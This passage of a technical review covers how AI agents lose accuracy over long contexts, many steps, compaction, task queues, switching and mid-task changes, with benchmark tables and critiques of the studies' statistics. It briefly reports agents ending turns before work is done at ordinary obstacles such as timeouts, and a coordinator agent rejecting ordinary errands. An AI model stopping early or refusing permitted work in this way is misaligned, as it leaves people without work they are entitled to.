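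Grok 4.1 kept an average score above 50 up to 2 million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 declined sharply beyond 256,000 tokens. At one million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below 40, GPT-4.1 scored below 30, and the open models' scores were negligible.

Fang and colleagues also varied the number and length of turns in the history while keeping its total length about the same. In one version, the tools return short answers and the log runs to hundreds of turns. In the other, they return long unfiltered lists and the log has far fewer turns. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 scored 47% on questions about the game's feedback with many short turns and 68% with fewer, longer ones. On questions about the tools' output, it scored 36% with short turns and 25% with long ones.

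They attribute this to how much text a model has to go through to gather the evidence for one answer. That averaged about 540 tokens for the kind of question GPT-4.1 did best on and 11,400 for the kind it did worst on. The other two kinds fall in between, and the one that required more text also had lower accuracy. Four averages are weak evidence for a general rule, especially as the questions also differ. But accuracy ranged from 25% to 68% at a single context length, so a test result labelled only "128K tokens" is incomplete, and it would help to record how far apart the needed facts are as well.

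### Why small error rates matter in long tasks

More steps would lower success even if the text never grew. Let r be the probability that an agent gets one step right, and H the number of steps. If every step has to be right and the steps are independent, then

success = r^H

An agent with an independent 99% chance of completing each step correctly succeeds on about 90% of 10-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. Raising the chance per step to 99.9% raises success on 100-step tasks to about 90%.

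The formula also shows how a load can do little visible harm in a short test and a lot in a long one. Suppose clutter lowers r from 0.99 to 0.98. Over 10 steps, success falls from 90% to 82%, a loss of about 9 points that a small test could easily miss. Over 50 steps, it falls from 61% to 36%, a loss of 24 points. Over 300 steps, it falls from 5% to 0.2%, a loss of only 5 points because success was already low without the clutter. Retention falls throughout, from 0.90 to 0.60 to 0.05. This is a good reason to report both the loss in points and retention when tasks differ in length.

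One way real agents can depart from the formula is by correcting their mistakes. If the agent with r = 0.99 notices and corrects half its errors, it behaves as if r were 0.995 and succeeds 61% of the time over 100 steps. If it corrects nine errors in ten, it succeeds 90% of the time. A test that ends a run at the first wrong step would not measure this ability.

Errors also tend to cluster, because some jobs are harder than others. Suppose an agent never fails a step in half of its jobs and has r = 0.98 in the other half. Its average r is 0.99, but its average success over 100 steps is 57%, above the 37% that the formula gives for 0.99. Applying an average r to long tasks can therefore underestimate success, though it can also overestimate it if r falls as the history grows.

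The number of steps depends partly on how the agent works. One agent may add up 40 invoices one at a time, while another writes a short script that adds them all. Zeng and colleagues let models call their tools from inside a program, so that only the final result entered the context. At 128K, this raised accuracy for all four models they tested, from 38.7% to 49.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 10.7% to 24.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Because the change reduces both the steps and the text, the results can't show which of the two had been the problem, though this may not matter to users who only want the work done.

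### Does the number of steps matter more than the amount of text?

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that it does. Mittal tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task: keeping account balances, tracking a variable as its value changes, applying a series of edits to a short string, and using a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. The tasks had 2 to 32 steps. Mittal fitted three curves to the decline in success, and r^H fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

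The fit is much less convincing for the link-following task, the only one where the agent chooses its own tool calls. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in all runs with 2 and 4 steps, 87% with 8 steps and 13% with 16. A constant r that gives 87% over 8 steps would give about 75% over 16. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 7% with 4 steps to 33% with 16, which no constant r can produce. The scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs. Chance could therefore explain some of the mismatch, but it is very unlikely to explain a fall from 87% to 13%. One possible cause is output that the harness could not read as a valid action, which affected 21% of all runs and became more common as the tasks grew longer.

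To separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length, Mittal gave models the first three kinds of task under three regimes. In the natural regime, the instructions arrive one per turn and the whole history stays in the context. In the compressed regime, they arrive over the same number of turns, but the model sees only recent turns and a carried-over state. In the padded regime, all the instructions arrive in a single turn. Models did best in the natural regime at every number of steps. Each time the number of steps doubled, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 in the natural regime, 0.69 in the compressed one and 0.40 in the padded one. The difference between natural and compressed was far too large to be chance, while natural and padded were statistically indistinguishable. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, must cause the decline,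 because a shorter context made it steeper.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The compressed regime shortened the context by removing some of the model's own earlier work, and Mittal acknowledges that this loss is a different problem from failing to find a fact in a long document. Compression may have helped by reducing the text but hurt more by discarding information. The padded regime, despite its name, adds no padding. Testing the claim requires a comparison in which the context gets longer while the steps and the information stay fixed, and none of the three regimes provides one. A history of 32 short instructions is also probably far shorter than the contexts in LOCA-bench, so the results can't rule out an effect of length at 100,000 tokens. Hadeliya and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison by adding text to the same tasks, and their models did much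 worse with the added text.

The experiment does support the more modest claim that agents can fail on long tasks even when the context is short. But the models tested range from Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3, and the three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) were all small models when they came out in 2024 and 2025. A current model may well follow a 16-link chain without trouble and fail only on a much longer one.

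Mittal also found that the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. Earlier errors may explain this drop more than a fatigue-like decline does. If an agent gets one account balance wrong, the later balances will be wrong too, even if it does every later sum correctly. A tester could check this by correcting the balance halfway through the run and seeing whether accuracy recovers.

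Mittal gives the mean r as 0.61 and says that with this value the formula predicts 42% success over 8 steps, 30% over 30 and 24% over 100. But 0.61 to the power 8 is about 2%, and Mittal doesn't explain the difference. Most likely, the projection calculates r^H separately for each combination of model and task and then averages the results, which gives a very different answer from averaging r first. For example, if one agent has r = 1 and another has r = 0.22, their mean r is 0.61. Over 8 steps the first always succeeds and the second almost never does, so their average success is 50%. The slow decline in the published figures fits this reading. An average of 24% over 100 steps is possible only if some combinations have an r above 0.98, because 0.98 to the power 100 is just 13%. If so, the 42% is an average over combinations that nearly always succeed and others that nearly always fail, and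 it can't be used to predict how one particular agent will do.

### What models of late 2026 lose in long contexts

Finding a fact in a long text is nearly a solved problem for the best models. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on MRCR, which tests whether a model can pick out the right one of eight similar items in a long conversation. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% with 512,000 to one million. Between the same two ranges, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 91.5% to 73.8%.

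Long contexts still lower scores more when a model has to connect many facts. GraphWalks fills the context with a list of links between points. In one version, the model has to find the points that lie a given number of links from a starting point. According to Agentpedia's summary of Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on this version with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. (The score is F1, which penalises both missing and wrong answers.) On an easier version, where the model only has to find the points that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 even with a million tokens.

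None of these tests requires an agent to act. Most of the LOCA-bench failures were of another kind, such as stopping after the first page of products or ignoring a required format, and a model could score 100% on MRCR and still make them. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide from November 2026, warns that on long, multi-step tasks the model sometimes ends its turn before the work is done, either listing what remains or stopping at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at lower effort settings. At least one of the older failures therefore persists in a current model, though the guide gives no rate. The LOCA-bench results are for models from late 2025, and retrieval scores can't be used to estimate how much of a 33-point loss a 2026 model would still have. An office can test this by running its own tasks at two or three lengths.

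The harness can also make a large difference. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports independent tests in unfamiliar game-like environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. It scored 99.9%, at lower cost, with a harness that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. Both features changed together, so the gain can't be credited to compaction alone. But a tester who used only the notes harness would have badly underestimated what the model could do over a long session.

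### Compaction as a remedy and a source of error

Compaction replaces the older history with a summary. This makes room in the context and removes clutter, but the summary may leave out something the agent will need. In its GPT-6 Astra announcement, OpenAI says each compaction can lose details such as why an earlier fix failed.

Losses can also accumulate, because later summaries often build on earlier ones. If each compaction has a 95% chance of preserving a particular detail, the detail has about a 77% chance of surviving five compactions. OpenAI introduced an alternative for its coding agent along with GPT-6 Astra. The model keeps notes across context windows and can search earlier windows for anything the notes omit. This should make omissions easier to repair, provided the agent detects them.

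Zeng and colleagues found almost no benefit from compaction in LOCA-bench. At 128K, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 13.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 21.3% to 24.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, and fell from 38.7% to 36.0% for GPT-5.2. Each change amounts to two runs out of 75. The comparison hardly tested compaction for Gemini and GPT-5.2, because the harness compacted only at 200,000 tokens and their ordinary runs averaged well below that. DeepSeek's limit was 100,000 tokens, and compaction lengthened its average run from 191,000 tokens to nearly 1.5 million, but only two more runs succeeded.

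VG and PS (2026), in *Bud ContextCompact 2.0*, ran a better-controlled experiment, though they work for the company that makes the product. They gave a 27-billion-parameter model 100 software repair tasks in a context window of about 49,000 tokens. Each task ran twice with compaction and twice without, and nothing else differed. In the 102 pairs of runs long enough for compaction to matter, the agent solved 54 tasks with compaction and 42 without. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 2 to 23 percentage points. In the 98 shorter pairs, it solved 45 with compaction and 44 without.

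Their definition of a long pair is worth copying. They counted a pair as long if the history in either run passed the compaction threshold. Selecting the runs in which compaction took place would have made the comparison unfair, because the treatment itself affects whether compaction happens.

Compaction helped, unexpectedly, by leaving the model more room to reason. Of the 200 runs without it, only two failed because the conversation itself had outgrown the context window. In 102, the model began a long stretch of reasoning and used up the remaining room. With compaction, 85 runs ended the same way. The benefit might therefore be smaller for a model that reasons more briefly or has a much larger window.

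The effect of compaction also depended on time. With a limit of 45 minutes or 60 turns, the agent solved 59 of 120 runs with compaction and 63 without, probably because each summary took nearly three minutes. In a smaller trial with a slightly larger window, starting compaction at 24,000 tokens seemed to help, while starting at 48,000 made little difference because most runs ended before reaching that point. Evaluators should therefore report the compaction threshold and the time limit with the score. The model that writes the summaries matters too. In an earlier experiment by VG and PS, a model with 1.2 billion parameters produced a usable summary in only 13 of 62 attempts.

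An office can test how compaction affects its own assistant by saving a run just before the harness would compact the history, then continuing it in three ways. One copy keeps the full history, if it fits in the context window. Another gets the harness's summary. The third gets a shortened history from which a person has removed only material that the remaining work doesn't need. If the third copy beats the first, the length of the history was hurting performance. If it also beats the second, the summary probably lost something useful. Repeating this several times for each of a few dozen saved runs would provide the comparison missing from Mittal's study. Reading the summaries alongside the failed runs should show which details were lost.

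## Running several tasks at once and interrupting them

An office assistant working through 40 invoices will usually be interrupted. Someone asks for a sales figure, someone else wants a meeting moved, and halfway through the manager decides that the total should leave out tax. Researchers test how agents handle such demands in four ways, each of which measures a different ability.

One design puts several problems in a single prompt. The model has all of them from the start, so the test measures how well it divides its effort and whether it leaves anything out. Another design gives the agent a queue of tasks that arrive over time on one machine, and the agent has to decide when to start each one and how many to run at once. A switching test makes the agent leave a task unfinished, work on others and come back, so it has to recall what the task required and how far it had got. A user can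 also change the task partway through, which tests whether the agent can drop an assumption it has already acted on.

### Several problems in one prompt

In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) put several questions from existing benchmarks into one prompt and told the model to answer them one by one. They tested 34 reasoning models on seven benchmarks. The version they published in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, has nine benchmarks. The table shows four models' results from the 2025 version, first with one question per prompt and then with several. The result for several questions is an average over four prompt sizes, from 3 to 12 questions for easy school mathematics (GSM8K) and from 2 to 5 for competition mathematics (AIME24) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

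| Model | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | AIME24 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.2 / 96.2 | 97.0 / 92.1 | 81.7 / 52.5 | 63.4 / 40.8 |
| o4-mini | 93.7 / 93.1 | 90.0 / 82.4 | 73.3 / 49.7 | 70.6 / 63.1 |
| o3-mini | 95.8 / 93.9 | 95.0 / 86.6 | 79.2 / 34.1 | 60.2 / 48.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.2 / 91.3 | 97.2 / 69.9 | 76.7 / 26.6 | 61.7 / 48.3 |

The models could handle several easy questions at once but not several hard ones. On AIME24, their scores were within 9 points of each other with one question per prompt, but up to 26 points apart with several.

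The models had the same limit of 32,000 output tokens however many questions they received, so running out of tokens could have caused part of the loss. Pan and colleagues tested this by raising the limit to 128,000, which made almost no difference. DeepSeek-R1's most common failures were reasoning errors and unanswered questions, and it often concentrated on the first question. Some smaller models did run out of tokens or repeat themselves endlessly.

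Accuracy was higher for questions near the start of the prompt, and higher overall when the easy questions came first. The models that handled several questions best used fewer tokens on the first question when others followed. This may be why models trained to reason briefly lost less accuracy. One such model, Efficient-R1-7B, scored 88.2% on MATH500 questions asked one at a time, while the model it was trained from scored 93.0%. With nine questions in the prompt, Efficient-R1-7B scored 66.0% and the original model scored 49.4%.

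All four models in the table date from 2025, and none of them used tools in these tests. A current model might well answer five AIME questions in one prompt easily, so a tester would need harder problems. The design is still worth copying because every question appears once in each position, which separates the effect of position from the difficulty of the question. An office can easily deal with omitted answers by having the harness send the questions separately or check that each one has an answer.

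### A queue of tasks on one machine

In AOS-Bench, Zhu and colleagues test whether an agent can manage work that arrives while it is busy. A program releases command-line tasks, such as building software or processing data, without revealing what will come later. The agent can look at every task released so far and choose which to claim. It can do each claimed task itself or hand it to a subagent, a separate copy of the model with its own context. A medium workload has 10 tasks that arrive over 20 minutes, with a session limit of 150 minutes. A heavy workload has 20 tasks that arrive over an hour, with a session limit of four hours.

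The scores below are the average credit per task, including partial credit. They exclude tasks whose graders failed to run. Small discrepancies in the losses come from rounding.

| System | Medium, alone (%) | Medium, stream (%) | Loss (points) | Heavy, alone (%) | Heavy, stream (%) | Loss (points) | Heavy retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 81.5 | 79.7 | 1.8 | 75.5 | 62.5 | 13.0 | 0.83 |
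| GLM-5.3 with Claude Code | 74.9 | 53.9 | 21.1 | 60.1 | 44.4 | 15.7 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 85.3 | 70.9 | 14.5 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 18.1 | 0.75 |
| Kimi-K3 with Kimi Code | 74.3 | 68.1 | 6.3 | 65.3 | 46.0 | 19.3 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code | 79.5 | 54.4 | 25.1 | 58.1 | 35.4 | 22.7 | 0.61 |

Every system lost at least 13 points on heavy workloads. On medium workloads, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 lost so few points that the drops could be due to chance. The medium and heavy workloads contain partly different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a longer queue.

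Most of the heavy loss came from work that the agents never started or didn't finish in time. Tasks that a system never claimed, hadn't finished at the time limit, or finished only after exceeding the memory allowance accounted for 7.3 of the 13.0 points that Claude Opus 5 lost. For the other systems, such tasks accounted for between 16.4 and 25.6 points, sometimes more than the total loss because other tasks went better in the stream. Tasks that a system completed normally added at most 1.3 points to the loss. The agents therefore failed mainly at managing the work, and much less often at solving the tasks they completed.

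The division isn't perfect, since an agent may leave a task unfinished because it's hard. The time limit also favours fast systems. Working through the scored heavy tasks one after another would have taken GPT-5.6 Sol about 246 minutes, just over the 240-minute limit, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 600 and GLM-5.3 about 720, so the slower systems had to overlap far more of their work to finish. On medium workloads, about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's loss came from tasks it had completed, so the quality of its work mattered too.

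Some systems did not overlap tasks when they needed to. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped claiming new tasks and worked on one at a time in every heavy run, and GLM-5.3 did so in some. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never claimed 48% of the released tasks and GLM-5.3 never claimed 25%, while Claude Opus 5 claimed them all. All three used Claude Code, so the harness alone can't explain the difference. Kimi-K3 did so badly in one of its three repeats of the thirty-task workload because it, too, held only one task at a time.

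Zhu and colleagues then tried four policies for taking on work, using GLM-5.3 throughout.

| Policy | Medium score (%) | Heavy score (%) | Heavy tasks claimed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | 39.5 | 28.6 | 30.0 |
| Agent decides | 53.9 | 44.4 | 75.9 |
| Agent decides, with advice on resources and taking on work | 60.2 | 39.2 | 86.1 |
| Always two at a time | 56.6 | 42.8 | 53.6 |

A fixed limit of two came within four points of the best agent-managed policy on both workloads, although it involves no judgement about the tasks or the machine. Advice led the agent to claim more heavy tasks but lowered its score, so the number of tasks an agent takes on is a poor measure of how well it manages them. Taking on too much at once can also use up the available memory. When all the heavy tasks arrived at the start rather than over an hour, GLM-5.3 claimed them sooner but scored 29.9%,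 and it exceeded the memory allowance in 7 of 15 runs, up from 2. Median processor use stayed below 30% under every policy while tasks waited, so processors were not the bottleneck.

These policy results come from one model, and a fixed limit of two might hold back a system such as Claude Opus 5. But the limit is easy to set in a harness, so an office should try it before relying on the model's judgement. The office should also decide how much speed matters, because every system delivered more correct work per minute in the stream than one task at a time, from 1.04 times as much for GPT-5.6 Sol on heavy workloads to 2.46 times as much for GLM-5.3.

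AOS-Bench has no priorities, deadlines or dependencies between tasks, and it releases work in order of arrival. An agent that answers an urgent customer last gets the same credit as one that answers that customer first. An office can test prioritization by giving a few requests real deadlines and reporting the success rate on those requests separately. The solvability check must then confirm that a sensible schedule can meet all the deadlines.

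### Switching between unfinished tasks

For Switch-SWE, Chang and colleagues ran 200 main tasks with and without requests from other unfinished repairs in between, using the matched schedules described earlier. Each repair has its own folder, so the half-finished code is still there when the agent returns. The agent has to use the conversation to recover what the user wanted and what remains to be done.

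The last two columns of the table split the tasks by where the interrupting repairs were. Nearby repairs changed different files from the main task but shared at least one code folder with it, while distant repairs shared none.

| Agent | Uninterrupted (%) | Switched (%) | Loss (points) | Loss, nearby repairs | Loss, distant repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with OpenCode | 46.5 | 31.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
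| GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex | 52.5 | 38.0 | 14.5 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Kimi-K3 with Kimi Code | 48.0 | 34.5 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with Codex | 41.0 | 28.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 53.5 | 41.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini CLI | 29.5 | 23.0 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| GLM-5.3 with OpenCode | 49.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

The average loss was 11.5 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash seems to cope well because it solved few tasks to begin with, but its retention of 0.78 is the same as Claude Opus 5's. GLM-5.3's loss of 6 points amounts to 12 tasks out of 200, which could be chance if 38 or more tasks had different outcomes in the two conditions. The overall result is much harder to attribute to chance, because all seven agents did worse.

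The average may still overstate how much switching reduces performance on ordinary work, because Chang and colleagues chose the main tasks partly based on the results of earlier runs. They fixed the choice before the reported runs, so it shouldn't create a loss where none exists, but it could favour tasks unusually sensitive to interruption.

Every agent's performance fell more when the interrupting repairs were distant, though one might expect similar tasks to interfere with each other most. Chang and colleagues suggest that nearby work may give the agent useful knowledge of the code, but they don't claim to have shown this, because the two groups contain different main tasks. Running the same main task with both kinds of interruption would settle the question.

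Chang and colleagues found two recurring problems in the transcripts. Agents confused the requirements of different tasks. At the end of one session, for example, an agent planned to collect changes from all the folders when it should have submitted only the main repair. Agents also lost track of a task's state, as when one added a later extension but left an earlier requirement unmet. Saving the files doesn't prevent either problem.

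They then built a module to address both. A model assigns each new request to a task and shows the agent only the history relevant to that task. If the model isn't confident enough, the agent gets the full history. The module also keeps notes on each task's goal, constraints, progress and remaining work. In OpenCode, it raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's switched score from 31.5% to 47.0% and GLM-5.3's from 43.0% to 48.5%. Selecting the history accounted for 11.0 of DeepSeek's 15.5-point gain and 3.5 of GLM's 5.5-point gain, and the notes accounted for the rest.

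The uninterrupted scores changed by only half a point, so the module reduced the harm from switching and did not simply make the agents better at repairs. With the module, switching lowered neither model's score by more than 1 point. The test covered two models in one harness, on the benchmark that motivated the module, so an office should expect a smaller benefit until someone repeats it elsewhere.

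The difficulty of a switching test depends partly on whether the interruption arrives during a step or between steps, and on whether anyone repeats the request when the agent returns. In *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot finishes its current step, carries out the more urgent instruction, and then receives its next original instruction again. This requires less memory than most office work, where nobody repeats the request. The benchmark also includes nested interruptions, in which a second urgent job interrupts the first and the robot has to finish the jobs in reverse order. An office test could include a few nested interruptions if its records contain them.

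### Changing the task under way

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of mid-task change: additions, where the user supplies a missing detail; revisions, where the user corrects a mistake in the request; and retractions, where the user drops a condition. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. A language model rewrote each request so that the new version and the later message together meant the same as the original. The message normally arrived 60% of the way through the run.

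The table gives success rates calculated from the outcomes Zou and colleagues report. The figure in brackets is for a run in which the agent never received the message but still had to produce the final result to pass.

| Model | Addition (%) | Revision (%) | Retraction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 (13) | 54 (2) | 52 (30) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 (13) | 41 (4) | 39 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 (8) | 37 (5) | 38 (18) |
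| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 (12) | 26 (2) | 30 (16) |
| Qwen3 | 27 (8) | 26 (1) | 28 (20) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 (8) | 18 (2) | 19 (13) |

The bracketed figures come from agents that never hear about the correction, which can succeed only by luck or if the correction makes little difference. The figures are therefore a lower bound on success rather than quiet scores, and nobody can calculate a loss from them. A quiet condition would be easy to add, because the original request already contains the correct details. A tester could give the agent that request at the start and compare the result with the interrupted run. Without that comparison, Claude Opus 4.5's 55% might reflect difficulty with either the change or the website.

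The same problem affects the results for repeated interruptions. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no interruptions to 21%, 36% and 42% with one, two and three. Each interruption supplied information that the agent needed, so the increase doesn't mean that interruptions themselves help.

Zou and colleagues also conclude that weaker models cope worse with late changes. This finding needs checking, because the published scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on all five websites at three of the four interruption times, which independent runs would almost never produce. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate did rise, from 47% when the change came early to 57% when it came late.

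In one of their examples, a user asks whether it is quicker to walk or drive to a university, and later changes the starting point. The failing agent may acknowledge the new message, but it leaves the old starting point in the map's form and reports times for the wrong route. An office assistant could make the same mistake by promising to leave out tax and then using a subtotal it had already calculated with tax. A grader reading the transcript should therefore check the total itself, not only whether the agent acknowledged the change.

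Speech makes interruptions harder because an agent has to know how much of its answer the user has heard. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Joi-Bench-Task*, interrupted five commercial voice agents while they were reading out results. On average, the agents resumed properly in 74% of cases after the user asked them to pause, but in only 49% after the user asked a question. Every agent answered the question, so the usual failure was not returning to the report. Results varied widely between agents. GPT Live 1.0 resumed after 100% of pauses and 90% of questions, while Realtime 2 resumed after 5% and 0%. Gemini 3.8 Live resumed after 90% of pauses but still left out 43% of the information.

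In another part of the test, users made five requests and, in some conversations, changed them while the tools were still running. The agents reported every required result in 80% of conversations without a change. The rate fell to 68% when the user gave one request priority, 74% when the user withdrew one, and 59% when the user added one.

These conditions require different numbers of results. If agents report each result independently, 80% success on five results implies about 95.6% on each one. Expected success would then be about 77% for the six results needed after an addition and 84% for the four needed after a withdrawal. The actual figures were 18 and 10 points lower, so the number of results can't explain the whole decline. However, with only 20 conversations per agent in each condition, one conversation changes an agent's score by 5 points.

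### Does one agent need to face this load?

A harness can often avoid these problems by giving each task a fresh session. If the invoices and the meeting never share a context, the agent can't confuse their requirements. A harness that sends every message to the right session would come close to the uninterrupted runs in Switch-SWE, so isolation could recover most of the 11.5 points on that benchmark. An office should consider this before paying for a model that copes better with switching.

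In *Context as a Resource*, Tian, Hu and Du (2026) compared one shared session with several ways of separating tasks, including their own system, ClonAct. In one group of 12 tests, the shared session passed 33% and ClonAct passed 92%. An instruction not to change any code, meant only for a quick lookup, could stop a code change the agent was making for another task. People waited an average of 28 seconds for a progress report from the shared session and 7 seconds for one from ClonAct.

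Separation helped most when requests came quickly. A version of the shared session that could delegate work, but had no instruction to do so, completed 97% of tasks when a request arrived about every 30 seconds and 67% when one arrived about every 12 seconds. On one of the faster streams, it spent 12 minutes on coding while 17 short errands waited, and only 3 of the 20 tasks succeeded. ClonAct completed 95% of tasks at the faster rate.

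But isolation doesn't always help. On 30 sets of unrelated everyday errands, the shared session passed 93%, ClonAct 90%, and a system with a separate coordinating agent 77%. An extra layer can introduce new failures, as when the coordinator sometimes rejected ordinary errands.

Conflicting changes are the main problem that isolation leaves unsolved. Tian and colleagues tested ten pairs of code changes that affected the same parts of a program. An undisturbed agent could complete nine of the ten pairs. The system with a coordinator, which used separate sessions, also passed 90% while each change was in its own copy of the code, but only 33% on average over three runs after it merged the copies. The shared session did better, passing 70% in its one run, because the agent could see the first change when making the second.

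ClonAct reached 63% by trying each merge in a separate copy and resolving conflicts before changing the main version. In one run, adding this step to the system with a coordinator raised its score from 10% to 80%, so most of the benefit seems to come from the trial merge. However, the sample was only ten pairs, and ClonAct's advantage across the three runs could be due to chance (p = 0.156).

Separate sessions can also compete for the same service. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes 11 coding agents that shared a rate-limited connection to a model provider. Three failed with connection errors, although the service could have handled all 11 one after another. In tests with 5 to 50 agents, between 72% and 100% failed without coordination. A scheduler that controlled when requests went out reduced the failure rate to between 0% and 18%. A tester who ran each session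 on its own would not have seen the problem.

An agent that delegates work to subagents also has to combine their results. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine main agents that kept working until their subagents reported back. On average, they succeeded on 26.0% of tasks when the reports arrived one by one and 29.7% when all the reports arrived together at the end. All nine did worse with separate arrivals, by 1 to 6 percentage points. They handled duplicate reports and failed subagents worst, although some of those low scores came from runs that ended before the report arrived. An instruction to rebuild the plan after every report only slightly improved how three of the agents handled reports. If the main agent has nothing useful to do in the meantime, it may be better to wait for all the reports.

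More elaborate systems combine isolation with other remedies. For workloads of more than 45 interleaved office tasks, *CORPGEN* (2026) gives subagents separate contexts and adds planning, summaries and several kinds of memory. It completed up to 15.2% of tasks, compared with 4.3% for a baseline. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from isolation, and a 15.2% completion rate is still far too low for an office to rely on.

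Isolating tasks in separate sessions doesn't prevent interruptions that change the task itself. For example, a correction to an invoice total has to reach the session that is calculating it. Isolation also doesn't determine which customer comes first. In AOS-Bench, agents could give each task to its own subagent, but some still left nearly half the work unclaimed.

An office can measure the benefit of isolation by running the same tasks in three conditions: each task alone, all tasks in one session, and each task in a fresh session with shared files and services. Suppose the success rates are 80%, 60% and 74%. Fresh sessions recover 14 of the 20 points lost in the shared session, and the remaining 6 are lost to what the sessions still share or to misrouted messages. The workload should include at least two requests that change the same file, such as a 5% price rise and a new discount column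 in the price list. The grader should check the final file for both changes, because each session may have saved a correct copy, with the later save overwriting the earlier one.

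## Raising the load in steps

An office with a list of stressors still has to decide how much of each to use and which to combine. People who train crews for stressful work face a similar decision, and Driskell and Johnston advise them to start gently.

### Why trainers increase stress gradually

Driskell and Johnston describe a disagreement among trainers. Some wanted realistic stress from the start, while others argued that introducing stress too early makes the setting confusing and demanding, which interferes with learning the basic skill. In 1986, Friedland and Keinan found support for a compromise in which trainees learn the skill in a simple setting and later stages add complexity and realism. In 1996 they gave three reasons for raising stress gradually: people get used to the stressors without being overwhelmed, they gain confidence and a sense of control, and they learn the task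 with less interference than under intense stress. Confidence matters because, according to a 1988 study by Keinan, stress training works only if trainees have some success during it.

Driskell and Johnston don't recommend full realism. Trainees know they are safe, so a simulator can't reproduce the fear of dying. If the time pressure is too high, trainees have little chance of succeeding and mostly learn that they fail.

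There is little evidence that the steps themselves help. McClernon and colleagues cite a review in which 67% of 37 studies found significantly better performance under stress after training in three phases, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of gradual exposure from that of the rest of the training. Their flight experiment doesn't test the steps either, because the ice water stayed at 9 °C throughout and the comparison group had no ice water. A direct test would compare gradual exposure with the same amount of practice at full stress.

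### What the steps are for in a test

An agent with fixed weights (the numbers a model learns during training) and no memory between runs learns nothing from the easier levels. Starting at the highest level does it no harm, so a tester can run the levels in any order, preferably a random one.

Steps are still useful because they show where performance drops. Suppose an agent loses 20 points when the context holds 200 unrelated messages. It might lose nothing up to 150 messages, or it might lose 18 points with only 20 messages. A test at 200 messages alone would give the same result in both cases. The office could solve the first problem by limiting the history to 150 messages, but the second probably requires a different agent or harness.

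More load doesn't always mean worse performance. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) increased one stressor at a time as agents moved through a simulated world. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best with moderate noise in their observations. Each result averages only five episodes, so chance could easily produce this pattern. Even so, running every planned level is safer than stopping after one that seems harmless.

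Raising the load in steps also shows which demands harm performance, and these vary with the work. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested five models under 12 kinds of disturbance, each defined by what it changes and how. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of long professional tasks, changes to procedures and redundant information did the most harm, but several other kinds were similarly damaging. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, most of the harm came from missing user information. An office therefore can't rely on a ranking of stressors based on someone else's work.

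The training argument applies again if an agent keeps notes between runs, because it could learn from the easier levels. Clearing the notes before each run prevents this. To find out whether gradual practice helps, the tester can make two copies of the agent with empty notes. One does 60 tasks at rising levels, while the other does 60 tasks at the top level. Both then do the same new tasks at the top level, starting each task with the notes they had after practice.

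### Gradual exposure when training a model

Wang and colleagues recommended training agents on noise that starts at a manageable level. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, tried this on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Several of these researchers had also worked on AgentNoiseBench. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task many times and successful attempts earn a reward. At most half of the attempts included noise, such as ambiguous requests or failing tools. The training software tracked how much each type of noise lowered performance. When the drop fell below 5 percentage points, the software made that noise harder and added it to more attempts.

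Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on food delivery tasks.

| Training | Noisy tasks (%) | Quiet tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rising noise, mixed with clean attempts | 21.50 | 22.25 |
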